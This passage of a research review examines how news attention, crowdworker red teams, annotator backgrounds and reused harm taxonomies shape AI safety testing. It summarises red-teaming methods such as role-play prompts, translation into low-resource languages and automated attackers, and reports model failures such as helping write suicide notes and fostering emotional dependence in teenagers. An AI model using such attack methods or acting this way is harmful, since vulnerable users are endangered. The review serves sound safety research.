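Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated a user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing when its details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide. In a few conversations, models helped users prepare for death, for example by writing farewell notes to relatives. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a model might urge the user to seek support and supply the text anyway. This is some progress, because older models were more likely to give the harmful content without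 such advice, but a test that only checks whether the answer mentions a crisis line would pass it.

Suicide notes were not among the first problems companies dealt with, even though the New York Times had published the mother's account a year earlier. Models seem to have improved most where the user is obviously in crisis, and less where the request looks ordinary and the danger depends on who is asking. Companies may have worked on suicide because of public attention, but they may have solved mainly the parts of the problem that were easiest to recognize.

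Smaller tests found a similar pattern. In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but consistently missed other mental health conditions in young people. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests of six models by Mpathic, a Seattle company. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled with risks that were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

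### Teenagers and crisis lines

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in the weeks before the launch and repeated the tests afterwards. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, the institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. The institute gets some of its money from the technology industry, including companies whose products it tests, but keeps editorial control of its results, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

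ChatGPT generally refused to give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and clinicians judged much of its advice sound. It was weaker at connecting teenagers with help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis line, a health professional or another medical resource. ChatGPT named at least one of these in 77% of its answers before the launch and 74% afterwards. It told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often after the launch (94%, up from 87%), but named a crisis line less often.

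| Condition | Named a crisis line before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

The new settings may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI could have altered the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. Some rows may also be based on only a few prompts. A crisis line is not always the best referral, either. For eating disorders, ChatGPT never named a crisis line, but it offered some kind of resource in 83% of its answers after the launch.

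Suicide and self-harm had the highest rate of referrals to crisis lines in both rounds, as one would expect if companies protect users best against the harm with the most publicity. Psychosis and mania fit that explanation less well. Both had been in the news, and OpenAI's standard tests had included them for almost a year, yet referrals were less common and fell sharply. The design of OpenAI's test may be part of the reason, because it checks for forbidden content, and a kind and accurate answer that names no crisis line could well pass.

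More referrals would not necessarily be better either. The psychiatrists thought that none of the 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them. The Youth AI Safety Institute warns that teenagers who see many unnecessary referrals may have stopped reading them by the time they need one.

The alerts to parents, which OpenAI had promised a week after the lawsuit, also worked less well than parents might expect. Testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between a few minutes and an hour on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. No parent received an alert. OpenAI later said that alerts work only after the accounts have been linked for about three hours, but some of the test accounts had been linked that long. In weeks of other testing, the institute sent hundreds of prompts that warranted a crisis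 resource and received four alerts.

Emotional reliance also remained a problem. Both before and after the launch, ChatGPT replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" when a tester said their friends thought they talked to it too much. OpenAI had reported a score of 0.976 on its own emotional reliance test the previous October. The two results don't contradict each other, because the institute tested a later version of ChatGPT and applied stricter standards for teenagers. But a near-perfect score on OpenAI's test evidently doesn't rule out answers that a lonely 13-year-old could take for friendship.

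Poor referral also occurs outside teenagers' accounts. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported research for TIME that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to direct users to help.

### From emergencies to everyday distress

OpenAI's testing has since expanded beyond the cases that made the news. By February 2026 it had new methods for simulating long conversations, where it had admitted its safeguards could weaken. That September, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that most tests of AI in mental health had concentrated on emergencies rather than covering the full range of conversations. It built the new benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, and meant it to cover people dealing with everyday stress or a difficult relationship as well as those in danger.

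A company that only wanted to avoid bad press would have little reason to test advice about everyday stress. Public attention in 2025 may have given OpenAI the staff and contacts to run these tests, which would fit Downs's expectation that institutions outlast the alarm that created them. But the alarm had not ended. By August 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI, Google and others faced multiple lawsuits over suicides, and Florida had also sued OpenAI. It will not be clear whether the broader tests will survive without that pressure until the cases are over and reporters have moved on.

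## How the people who write and label the data affect coverage

OpenAI asked clinicians to help write and judge its mental health tests, but many safety datasets come from people with no special knowledge of the harms in them. These people may not think to test for a harm, or may not recognise a harmful answer when they see one. For example, a tester who has never had an eating disorder might not think of asking a chatbot how little they can eat in a day. If somebody else does ask, an annotator might see nothing wrong with a friendly answer that gives a number. Better annotators would solve only the second problem, because annotators only label conversations that already exist.

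### 324 people and 38,961 attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail the early Anthropic project that relied on untrained crowdworkers. The 324 workers, all in the United States, produced 38,961 attacks, each a short conversation with a chatbot. Anthropic asked them to make the chatbot say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and suggested a few topics, but otherwise let them choose the subject. After each message, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic deliberately did not define "harmful". It trained a preference model on many of these choices, so the workers influenced both which subjects the model learned about and which answers it scored badly.

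About 50 of the workers wrote about 80% of the attacks, which is roughly 31,200 attacks, or 623 each. The other 274 workers wrote about 28 each. A dataset with hundreds of contributors can therefore mostly reflect the attacks that a few dozen people thought of.

How much this matters depends on how many people know about a harm. If a proportion $p$ of people know about it, the probability that none of $n$ randomly chosen people do is

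$$P(\text{nobody knows}) = (1-p)^n$$

If 2% of people know about a harm, a random group of 50 has a 36% chance of including no one who knows about it, and a group of 324 has a 0.1% chance. This assumes each person's knowledge is independent of everyone else's, which is unlikely if they found the job through the same website or follow the same news.

A harm enters the dataset only if someone who knows about it writes an attack that uses it. Suppose each worker who knows about the harm has a 1% chance of using it in any given attack. If all 324 workers had written the same number of attacks, about 120 each, the probability that the dataset contained no example of the harm would be about 0.01. With the actual division of work, it is about 0.09, because most of the workers who know about the harm write too few attacks to be likely to use it.

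Ganguli and colleagues identified some of the gaps themselves. The chatbots' training data included computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks that asked for a malicious program. Anthropic staff found that a chatbot would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character, but the dataset lacked such attacks. The pay also encouraged repetition. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for one thing after another.

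Reviewers later tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. Discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent misconduct such as lying were the most common, while self-harm and child abuse were among the less common. The workers may have picked subjects prominent in public debate, but Anthropic's request for offensive remarks could explain the pattern just as well. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single sentence to more than 500 words. They argue that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, which would mean that the people who write them affect coverage before testing starts.

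### What testers try and what users report

Comparing testers' attacks with users' complaints gives some idea of what testers fail to think of. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) sorted conversations from four sources into 20 groups by subject. The first three sources were Anthropic's dataset, a public red-teaming contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, and the researchers' own exercise at Google DeepMind, also called STAR, in which they told each tester which rule to make the model break. The fourth was a set of real conversations that users of a commercial model had flagged because it behaved in an undesired way. The table gives shares for five of the groups, calculated from the study's counts.

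| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |

Advice and recommendations were the subject of nearly a third of the conversations that users flagged, but of hardly any of the testers' conversations. Testers trying to make a model misbehave naturally ask for something bad, whereas a person who gets poor advice has usually asked an ordinary question.

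The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Users probably flagged many answers that were merely unhelpful, and somebody who gets help with a crime has no reason to flag the answer. STAR's testers also couldn't upload documents, which may have kept them away from some common uses. But bad advice can still do harm, and a company that relied on any of the three exercises would have had few examples of it.

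The three exercises also focused on different subjects. STAR's most common subjects were the ones its instructions named. The other two gave testers more freedom, yet Anthropic's workers mostly tried malicious requests and explicit stories, while the DEF CON contestants often tried to obtain passwords and personal data. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions did not produce broader coverage than specific ones.

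### Who recognises a harmful answer

STAR also tested whether annotators' backgrounds affect their judgement. The researchers told testers to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about particular groups, such as Black women, and then gave most of these conversations to annotators from the targeted group and some to annotators outside it.

Annotators from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives the outsiders' figure as 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) If the group's own judgement is correct, outsiders would miss about 60 violations in every 1,000 conversations. The difference was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but could easily be due to chance for stereotypes (44% against 41%). Only 17% of the conversations had annotators of both kinds, so some of the gap may come from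 differences between the conversations.

Annotators who belonged to the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Annotators outside the group seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced statement. A company that replaced one kind of annotator with the other might therefore start missing some violations even as it caught new ones.

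Testers who belonged to the targeted group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%, a gap that could be chance. Background therefore seems to have mattered more for recognising these harms than for provoking them. But the researchers told every tester which rule to break and which group to target, so the result suggests that outsiders can elicit a harm once somebody has named it. It doesn't show whether they would have thought of the harm themselves.

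All of STAR's participants lived in the United States, which is a common limitation. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that reported both where annotators came from and demographics such as age and gender, and found eight. They estimate that labelling without regard to culture would mark roughly 10% of items in the datasets they examined as safe, even though people from at least one cultural background would judge them unsafe.

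The same study gives a reason to expect only limited gains from recruiting annotators by category. Age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for only about 5% of the variation between annotators, and cultural region for about the same, so two annotators who match on all of these can still disagree a great deal. In Anthropic's project, reviewers and the original workers agreed only modestly on whether an attack had succeeded, with a score of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of image safety, found that people's ratings also changed depending on whether they judged the harm to themselves or to others, and that the size of this change varied between groups.

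Some newer projects recruit annotators locally. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) describes a benchmark whose annotators decide whether an answer encourages harm or illegal acts in the legal and social context of a particular place. For India, it used four annotators each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. Recruiting locally is better than asking Americans to judge what is dangerous in Chennai, but four people can't represent the range of opinion among tens of millions of Tamil speakers.

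### Testing by the people a stereotype targets

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked members of a stereotyped group to write the attacks as well as judge the answers. They recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as inferior to those from prestigious universities in the capital. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express this prejudice. Together, the participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

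Many of the attacks drew on the participants' own lives. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a graduate of a regional university and then gossips about the graduate to a friend. Another participant asked the chatbot whether to go on a blind date with such a graduate. An outsider could invent these scenes only if they knew that prejudice against graduates of regional universities extends to tutoring and dating.

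Participants' experience also affected which answers they called harmful. They consistently judged an answer harmful when it took discrimination for granted and advised the person to overcome it through their own efforts. An annotator who had never faced the prejudice might well read the same answer as encouragement.

The work sharply increased participants' distress and negative feelings. It also made them more conscious of stigma and lowered their regard for their group, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. One said of the chatbot's prejudiced answers that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, even though the researchers had excluded seven applicants who seemed at risk of trauma and had monitored participants for distress. Most participants still viewed the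 experience positively and were willing to do it again, and 14 wanted more time.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these attacks outsiders would have missed, or whether offensive answers about some other group would have been less upsetting. The participants' experience helped them find examples within a harm category, but the researchers chose the stereotype and supplied attack templates, so the study did not test whether participants would have proposed the category themselves.

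Participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours. Inside companies, people may do similar work without extra pay. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research finding that responsible AI work often falls on employees from marginalised groups, who do it voluntarily and whose careers rarely benefit. A company that relies on this will probably learn most about the harms its own staff have experienced, for as long as they keep volunteering.

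### The makers of red-teaming datasets

Crowdworkers and volunteers usually work within a plan someone else made. To learn how people make such plans, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had created red-teaming datasets or reused them in research. The interviewees worked in eight countries, but all had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

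Nineteen of the 22 studies used single exchanges, in which a user sends one message and the model answers it. Harms that build up over a conversation cannot appear in this format, so more diverse annotators would not help these tests find them.

Public attention influenced some of these researchers directly. One became interested in red teaming after seeing Reddit users share conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another saw people on a forum discussing how to "tame" a chatbot, and collected their posts as data. Both encountered this attention in online communities they happened to read, so national headlines and opinion polls would be a poor measure of it. Among the other researchers, one wanted to check models against the European Union's AI Act, another had entered a competition, and several wanted to develop new technical methods.

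Individual researchers' judgments about severity and relevance also affected whole datasets. One researcher concentrated on illegal activities because they seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. A team building a dataset about stigmas asked people for examples and searched published papers, but kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. Researchers who reused existing data mostly kept its harm categories.

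Professional incentives may discourage people from filling gaps in coverage. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues disliked rewriting prompts because it contributed little to the technology. Someone who writes 500 realistic questions from elderly patients may get less credit than someone who finds a slightly better way to extract a bomb recipe. The interviewees also often did not specify whom a risk would affect, and tested for a generic user without considering groups such as children or older people.

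Only three of the interviewees came from industry, so their accounts don't show how companies build private datasets. Outsiders know less about those datasets, partly because companies require red teamers to sign non-disclosure agreements (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*). Unlike most PhD students, companies can also afford to hire clinicians and weapons experts.

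### The people a test is written for and the people a system serves

A test can give accurate results for the people its authors had in mind but little information about everyone else who uses the system. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) calls this difference between the tested and the served population the threat-model coverage gap and compares it with failures in medicine and cryptography.

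From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials. Even well-designed trials could therefore reveal little about the right dose for women. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, had a similar problem because manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Researchers had documented the effect 15 years earlier, long before anyone acted on it.

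In cryptography, researchers spent about two decades judging systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson examined fraud at cash machines and found that criminals exploited faulty software, installation mistakes and careless bank procedures, and almost never broke the mathematics. Researchers with other backgrounds later discovered further kinds of attack, such as working out a secret key from how long a computer takes to use it. Better mathematical analysis would not have led to that attack, because it didn't consider timing.

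These parallels explain how a valid test can mislead, but they don't show how often narrow testing fails, because Gaikwad chose cases in which it did. For more direct evidence, Gaikwad tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, on harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English. When software translated the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, the model gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375, or 9.3%. If two-fifths of such requests were in those five languages, about 3.7% of all the answers would be unsafe, but the rate measured in English would still be zero.

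The experiment has several weaknesses. Another small model classified the answers as safe or unsafe, and no native speaker checked the classifications. The 375 requests are 75 requests in five translations, so they provide less evidence than 375 different ones would. Poor translation may have caused some of the failures, and newer models may do better. Still, the result shows that a model can score perfectly in English and fail in other languages. Because every request was translated from the benchmark, the experiment can't show which locally specific harms the benchmark lacks.

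Companies can also learn about gaps after release and correct them without changing who writes the tests. Gaikwad accepts that this partly works. In 2023, other researchers got GPT-4 to answer 79% of harmful requests by translating them. That rate is much higher than in the newer experiment, though the models and methods differ. But a company can correct only the failures it hears about, and incident databases draw largely on news in English, so the people who could fix a harm to Yoruba speakers are less likely to hear about it.

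### Whether automated red teaming removes the problem

Software can now do much of a red team's work. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI reports that its automated attacker substantially outperformed human red teamers on an existing set of challenges, but acknowledges that people may find scenarios or types of attack that the attacker misses. If a company already knows which harm it wants to test for, automation is usually the better way to search for failures. Automation also solves the problem of the prolific 50, since a program can write as many attacks for the last harm on a list as for the first.

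Writing the list of harms is harder to automate. Gaikwad argues that a program searching within a fixed set of harm categories can't discover that a category is missing, because that usually takes familiarity with the place where the harm occurs. This seems right for a program that only searches a list, but a company can also ask a language model to extend the list. A good model is trained on text about more countries and occupations than any red team has read about, and would probably suggest many harms that an English-speaking team had missed. Somebody would still have to ask for the suggestions, decide which were serious and pay for the tests. In Gaikwad's experiment, a person chose to include Yoruba, and software then translated the requests and scored the answers in about two hours.

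Gaikwad also says the claim about missing categories would fail if an automated attacker working from an English-centred taxonomy found locally specific harms at the same rate as people from the places concerned. This experiment would be fairly simple to run and more useful than another test of whether people or programs succeed more often at the same fixed task.

The wording of the instructions people give an automated attacker also affects its results. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three broad kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. For physical harm, for example, the least detailed version named only the category, the next specified loss of life, and the most detailed added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five other models,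 for a total of 22,500 attempts.

The least and most detailed versions succeeded more often than the intermediate one. Instructions had higher success rates when they included examples of harm and lower rates when they defined the harm. The experiment measured how often attacks worked, not how many kinds of harm they covered, so an instruction that produced the same successful attack 100 times would get a perfect score. Still, the results show that two companies using the same automated attacker could reach different conclusions about a model because their staff worded the task differently.

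Automated labelling has similar limits. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of language models disagreed on 10% to 20% of samples when labelling BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset. A company that uses a single model as its annotator won't see this disagreement, but it will still be choosing one contestable set of judgements over others. Saakyan and colleagues found that models could not reliably reproduce the judgements of people from different cultures, but were more useful for predicting which items those people would disagree about. A company could send those items to human annotators, and so spend a limited budget on the labels most likely to be wrong.

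### Whether a diverse team still follows the same news

People with different backgrounds may have learned about AI's dangers from the same stories. If so, hiring a more varied team would add fewer new ideas than a company might expect. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, people can learn about a harm only from one news story, which has an even chance of appearing. If it appears, 4% of people will know about the harm, and otherwise nobody will. The average is still 2%, but a team of 324 will now miss the harm about half the time, rather than about one time in 700. Adding another 324 people who follow the same news would hardly help.

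Two studies give some reason to take this seriously. King and colleagues detected no difference in how their news stories affected different groups. Most participants in the South Korean study had only a superficial knowledge of AI's risks from the news, typically that chatbots make things up. If they had been free to choose any harm, they might well have started with invented facts.

But once the researchers gave the writers a subject close to their own lives, the news no longer limited what they wrote. They wrote about job interviews, family meals and tutoring because they had experienced these situations or heard about them from people they knew. A mix of ages, languages and occupations should therefore help most with everyday harms, such as prejudice, bad advice and products that confuse older users. It should help much less with harms that almost nobody has experienced, such as assistance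 with a biological weapon, and companies need specialists for those.

This division is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. Researchers could randomly assign testers to read different news before an open-ended exercise and compare the harms they try. If a varied team's attacks followed the news as closely as a uniform team's, companies would have to assign neglected subjects deliberately, even to diverse teams.

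## How harm categories persist in later datasets and in trained behaviour

A published list of harms can stay in use for years, even though news coverage of a harm may last only a few weeks. Researchers who need test questions often take them from an older dataset, along with its harm categories. A few people's choices in 2023 can therefore affect what others test for in 2026. The effect on the models is less certain, because a model that learns to handle one harm often gets better at handling others too.

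### From two usage policies to thousands of prompts

HEx-PHI is a much-reused set of harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) describes how its creators drew 11 categories from the uses prohibited by OpenAI's usage policy and Meta's policy for Llama 2, then collected 30 requests for each. The categories, which *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) lists in full, include malware, child abuse, political campaigning and tailored financial advice.

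Medical advice was dropped at this stage. OpenAI's policy had a rule against telling people whether they had a health condition or how to treat one, and Meta's banned the unlicensed practice of medicine. HEx-PHI's comparison of the two policies included these rules, but the dataset has no category for them.

*A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* (Röttger, 2025) lists a newer dataset, HarmEval, that still has no category for medical advice. It uses the same 11 categories, with 550 machine-written requests based on the OpenAI and Meta policies. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) sorted their data with HEx-PHI's taxonomy but called one category "unqualified professional advice", which is broad enough to include medicine. Even this broader category would not help much with wrong doses, because tests like these mostly check whether a model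 refuses, not whether its advice is correct.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, tried to correct gaps and imbalances by merging the categories of ten earlier datasets, including HEx-PHI. GPT-4 sorted the old prompts into the merged list. Four of the researchers then read the prompts that didn't fit and added or split categories until all four were satisfied, ending up with 44 categories.

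The prompts in the older datasets are unevenly distributed across harm categories. Fraud, for example, has about three times as many as self-harm. These datasets all predate the heavy publicity about chatbots and suicide, so the imbalance is consistent with public attention affecting coverage. But fraud prompts may also be easier to write.

Xie and colleagues wrote enough new prompts to give every category in SORRY-Bench ten. Only 26 of the final 440 were identical to older ones, so they took categories from earlier datasets much more than wording. They then rephrased each prompt in 20 ways, using slang, misspellings and other languages, which added 8,800 prompts. Rephrasing could not add a harm that was missing from the 44 categories. Six of HEx-PHI's seven creators also worked on SORRY-Bench, so some of the continuity between the two may come from the people rather than the data.

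Researchers were still using HEx-PHI in 2026, for example in *DataShield*. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes it as "ensuring comprehensive coverage of potential risks", although it covers only part of what two companies prohibited in 2023. Other projects combine older datasets. *RedBench* sorts 29,362 samples from 37 of them into 22 risk categories. *SoSBench* (2025), like HEx-PHI, draws on usage policies, summarising those of seven developers.

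Using seven usage policies is better than using two, but such policies emphasise misuse because companies write them mainly to tell users what they may not do. A list of harms taken from them will therefore tend to leave out harm to people who ask for nothing forbidden, such as a lonely user who grows dependent on a chatbot.

Reused datasets can also carry labels that don't mean what a later user assumes. Kumar and colleagues checked two popular training sets of paired answers. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" meant only the safer of two answers, and 82.2% of the chosen answers were unsafe. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, "rejected" often meant less helpful, and 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. Kumar and colleagues then kept only the pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of the original 92,840.

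Reusing prompts lets people compare this year's models with last year's, and it saves a small team from writing hundreds of unpleasant new prompts.

### Two reviews of the available datasets

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 public text datasets for testing or improving language model safety, dating from June 2018 to December 2024. The researchers already knew of 44, gathered 51 more from people who saw their website, and found the last 49 by following references.

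Reuse of older datasets grew quickly. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older ones, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. Language models wrote all the prompts in about a fifth of the datasets published since 2023. People wrote about half of the 144 datasets by hand, but they were mostly the researchers themselves, and very few datasets contained natural conversations between users and models.

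At the end of 2024, 113 of the 144 datasets (78.5%) were only in English. One dataset covered 106 languages, but its creators had machine-translated the test cases from English. The other 143 covered 31 languages in total. Röttger's online catalogue had grown to 149 datasets by April 2025, and even if none of the five additions was in English, the English-only share would still have been about 76%. Newer projects such as Pluralis have added local languages.

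Röttger and colleagues also examined how developers used these datasets in the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. Sixteen releases reported some safety score. The 29 releases used only 14 of the public datasets between them, and the five most common came from 2020 or 2022. But 11 of the 16 also used private data, so the history of public datasets covers only part of what companies test.

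Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and sorted them by how well people already understood the risks being tested:

- 170 tested only predefined, known risks, typically with fixed prompts.
- 33 searched for new examples of a kind of failure that researchers already expected.
- 5 tested problems familiar from other research but neglected in safety testing, such as worse performance on unfamiliar data.
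- 2 could reveal behaviour that nobody had predicted.

The first number is less damning than it looks, because someone has to think of a risk before writing questions about it. It's harder to excuse that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) specified which risks they left out. Someone who sees a good score on one of the others can't easily tell whether the model handled a particular harm well or was never tested on it.

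### Whether protection carries over to harms left out of training

Gaps in the data would matter less if training against some harms also protected people from the rest. Researchers can check this by removing a harm from the training data and testing the model on it. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They first trained it only to be helpful, and it then gave harmful answers to 92% of 240 harmful requests.

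They next trained several versions on 1,000 examples each, half of them about safety. Some versions got safety examples from many categories. Others got only harassment examples, excluding any that also involved weapons, or only examples of illegal acts, excluding misinformation. To write the model answers, they used four sets of ethical principles, based on virtue, duty, consequences and obedience to humans.

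The table gives the share of harmful answers on the two harms left out. Without any safety training, the rates were 97.6% for chemical and biological requests and 90.7% for misinformation.

| Principles | Chemical and biological: broad training | Harassment only | Misinformation: broad training | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 8.6% | 44.3% | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| Duty | 7.6% | 36.7% | 3.0% | 15.2% |
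| Consequences | 13.8% | 31.9% | 5.2% | 24.4% |
| Obedience | 10.5% | 44.3% | 24.1% | 28.9% |

One way to express how much protection carried over is to divide the improvement from narrow training by the improvement from broad training:

$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{h_{\text{none}} - h_{\text{narrow}}}{h_{\text{none}} - h_{\text{broad}}}$$

Here $h$ is the rate of harmful answers with no safety training, narrow training or broad training. With the virtue principles, carry-over for chemical requests was (97.6 − 44.3) / (97.6 − 8.6), or about 60%. Across the four sets of principles, carry-over was 60% to 78% for chemical and biological requests and 78% to 93% for misinformation.

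Training only on harassment examples gave the models a lot of protection against chemical and biological requests, but they still gave harmful answers to them two to five times as often as models with broad training. All the models had the same number of safety examples, so a company with a fixed budget would probably do better to spread it over many harms than to concentrate on one.

The figures come from one small model, 42 chemical and biological requests, and 54 misinformation requests. The chemical category is milder than it sounds, since it includes a question about where to buy party drugs. Carry-over might differ for a large model, or for a harm where the requests look less like ordinary bad requests.

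The same study unintentionally shows how a gap can spread from training to testing. Its benchmark, HarmBench, originally included copyright violations, but Del Pinal and colleagues dropped those items because even the models with broad training did badly on them. They thought this was probably because the training data had no decent copyright examples. The overall scores therefore do not reflect this weakness.

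More often, a harm has some training examples but not many. Kumar and colleagues compared 11 such categories, using three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safeguards others had removed. They trained the models on the cleaned pairs and tested them on HEx-PHI, SORRY-Bench and a third set of harmful requests.

| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Harmful answers, standard training | Harmful answers, staged training |
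|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
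| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With standard training, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of requests in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, and to 16.5% of requests in the other categories. The other categories include a catch-all for requests that were mostly not clearly harmful, which had a rate of 51.8%. Without the catch-all, the rate for the other categories is about 14%, about half the rate for the categories with few training prompts.

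The researchers didn't vary each category's share, so something else about the categories may explain part of the difference. Child sexual abuse had the fewest examples and no harmful answers, perhaps because it is so clearly wrong. By contrast, many people would consider a request for a campaign speech or legal advice harmless.

The training method mattered more than the number of examples in a category. The researchers' staged method sorts the pairs by how readily the untrained model already produces the safe answer, starts with the easy ones and gradually introduces harder ones. It cut the rate in the thinly covered categories to 7.5%, lower than standard training achieved in the well-covered ones. A better method can therefore make up for some missing data, though the well-covered categories still had a lower rate under the same method, at 4.4%.

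Protection against a harm in one kind of task can also fail to carry over to another. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on models that can answer questions about an image or mark where something is in it. Training a model to refuse harmful marking requests made it refuse more often in both tasks, but after training to refuse harmful questions, it still marked things for harmful purposes almost as often as before. A company that covered every harm, but only with typed questions, might therefore still have gaps in other tasks.

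One reason for carry-over may be that models use some of the same internal parts to handle different harms. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that disabling the parts of a model most involved in one kind of harmful answer also made other kinds much less common. The parts involved in harmful answers about malware overlapped substantially with those for physical harm, but the parts involved in harmful answers hardly overlapped with those for trivia questions.

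Released models also perform unevenly across safety categories. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories and below 70 in three others. Since xAI's training data are private, outsiders can't tell whether the low scores reflect missing examples.

None of these experiments left out a language, so the evidence on languages is less direct. Xie and colleagues found that models' safety was inconsistent in languages with little training text, and the model in Gaikwad's test was safe in English but sometimes failed in other languages. Neither study controlled the models' training data, but both results fit partial carry-over.

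### Whether principles can cover harms that nobody listed

A company might not need an example of every harm if it could teach a model why harm is wrong. A person with good judgement doesn't need a special rule for dealing with users who think aircraft are stealing their thoughts. If models can learn this kind of judgement, the categories in old datasets matter much less.

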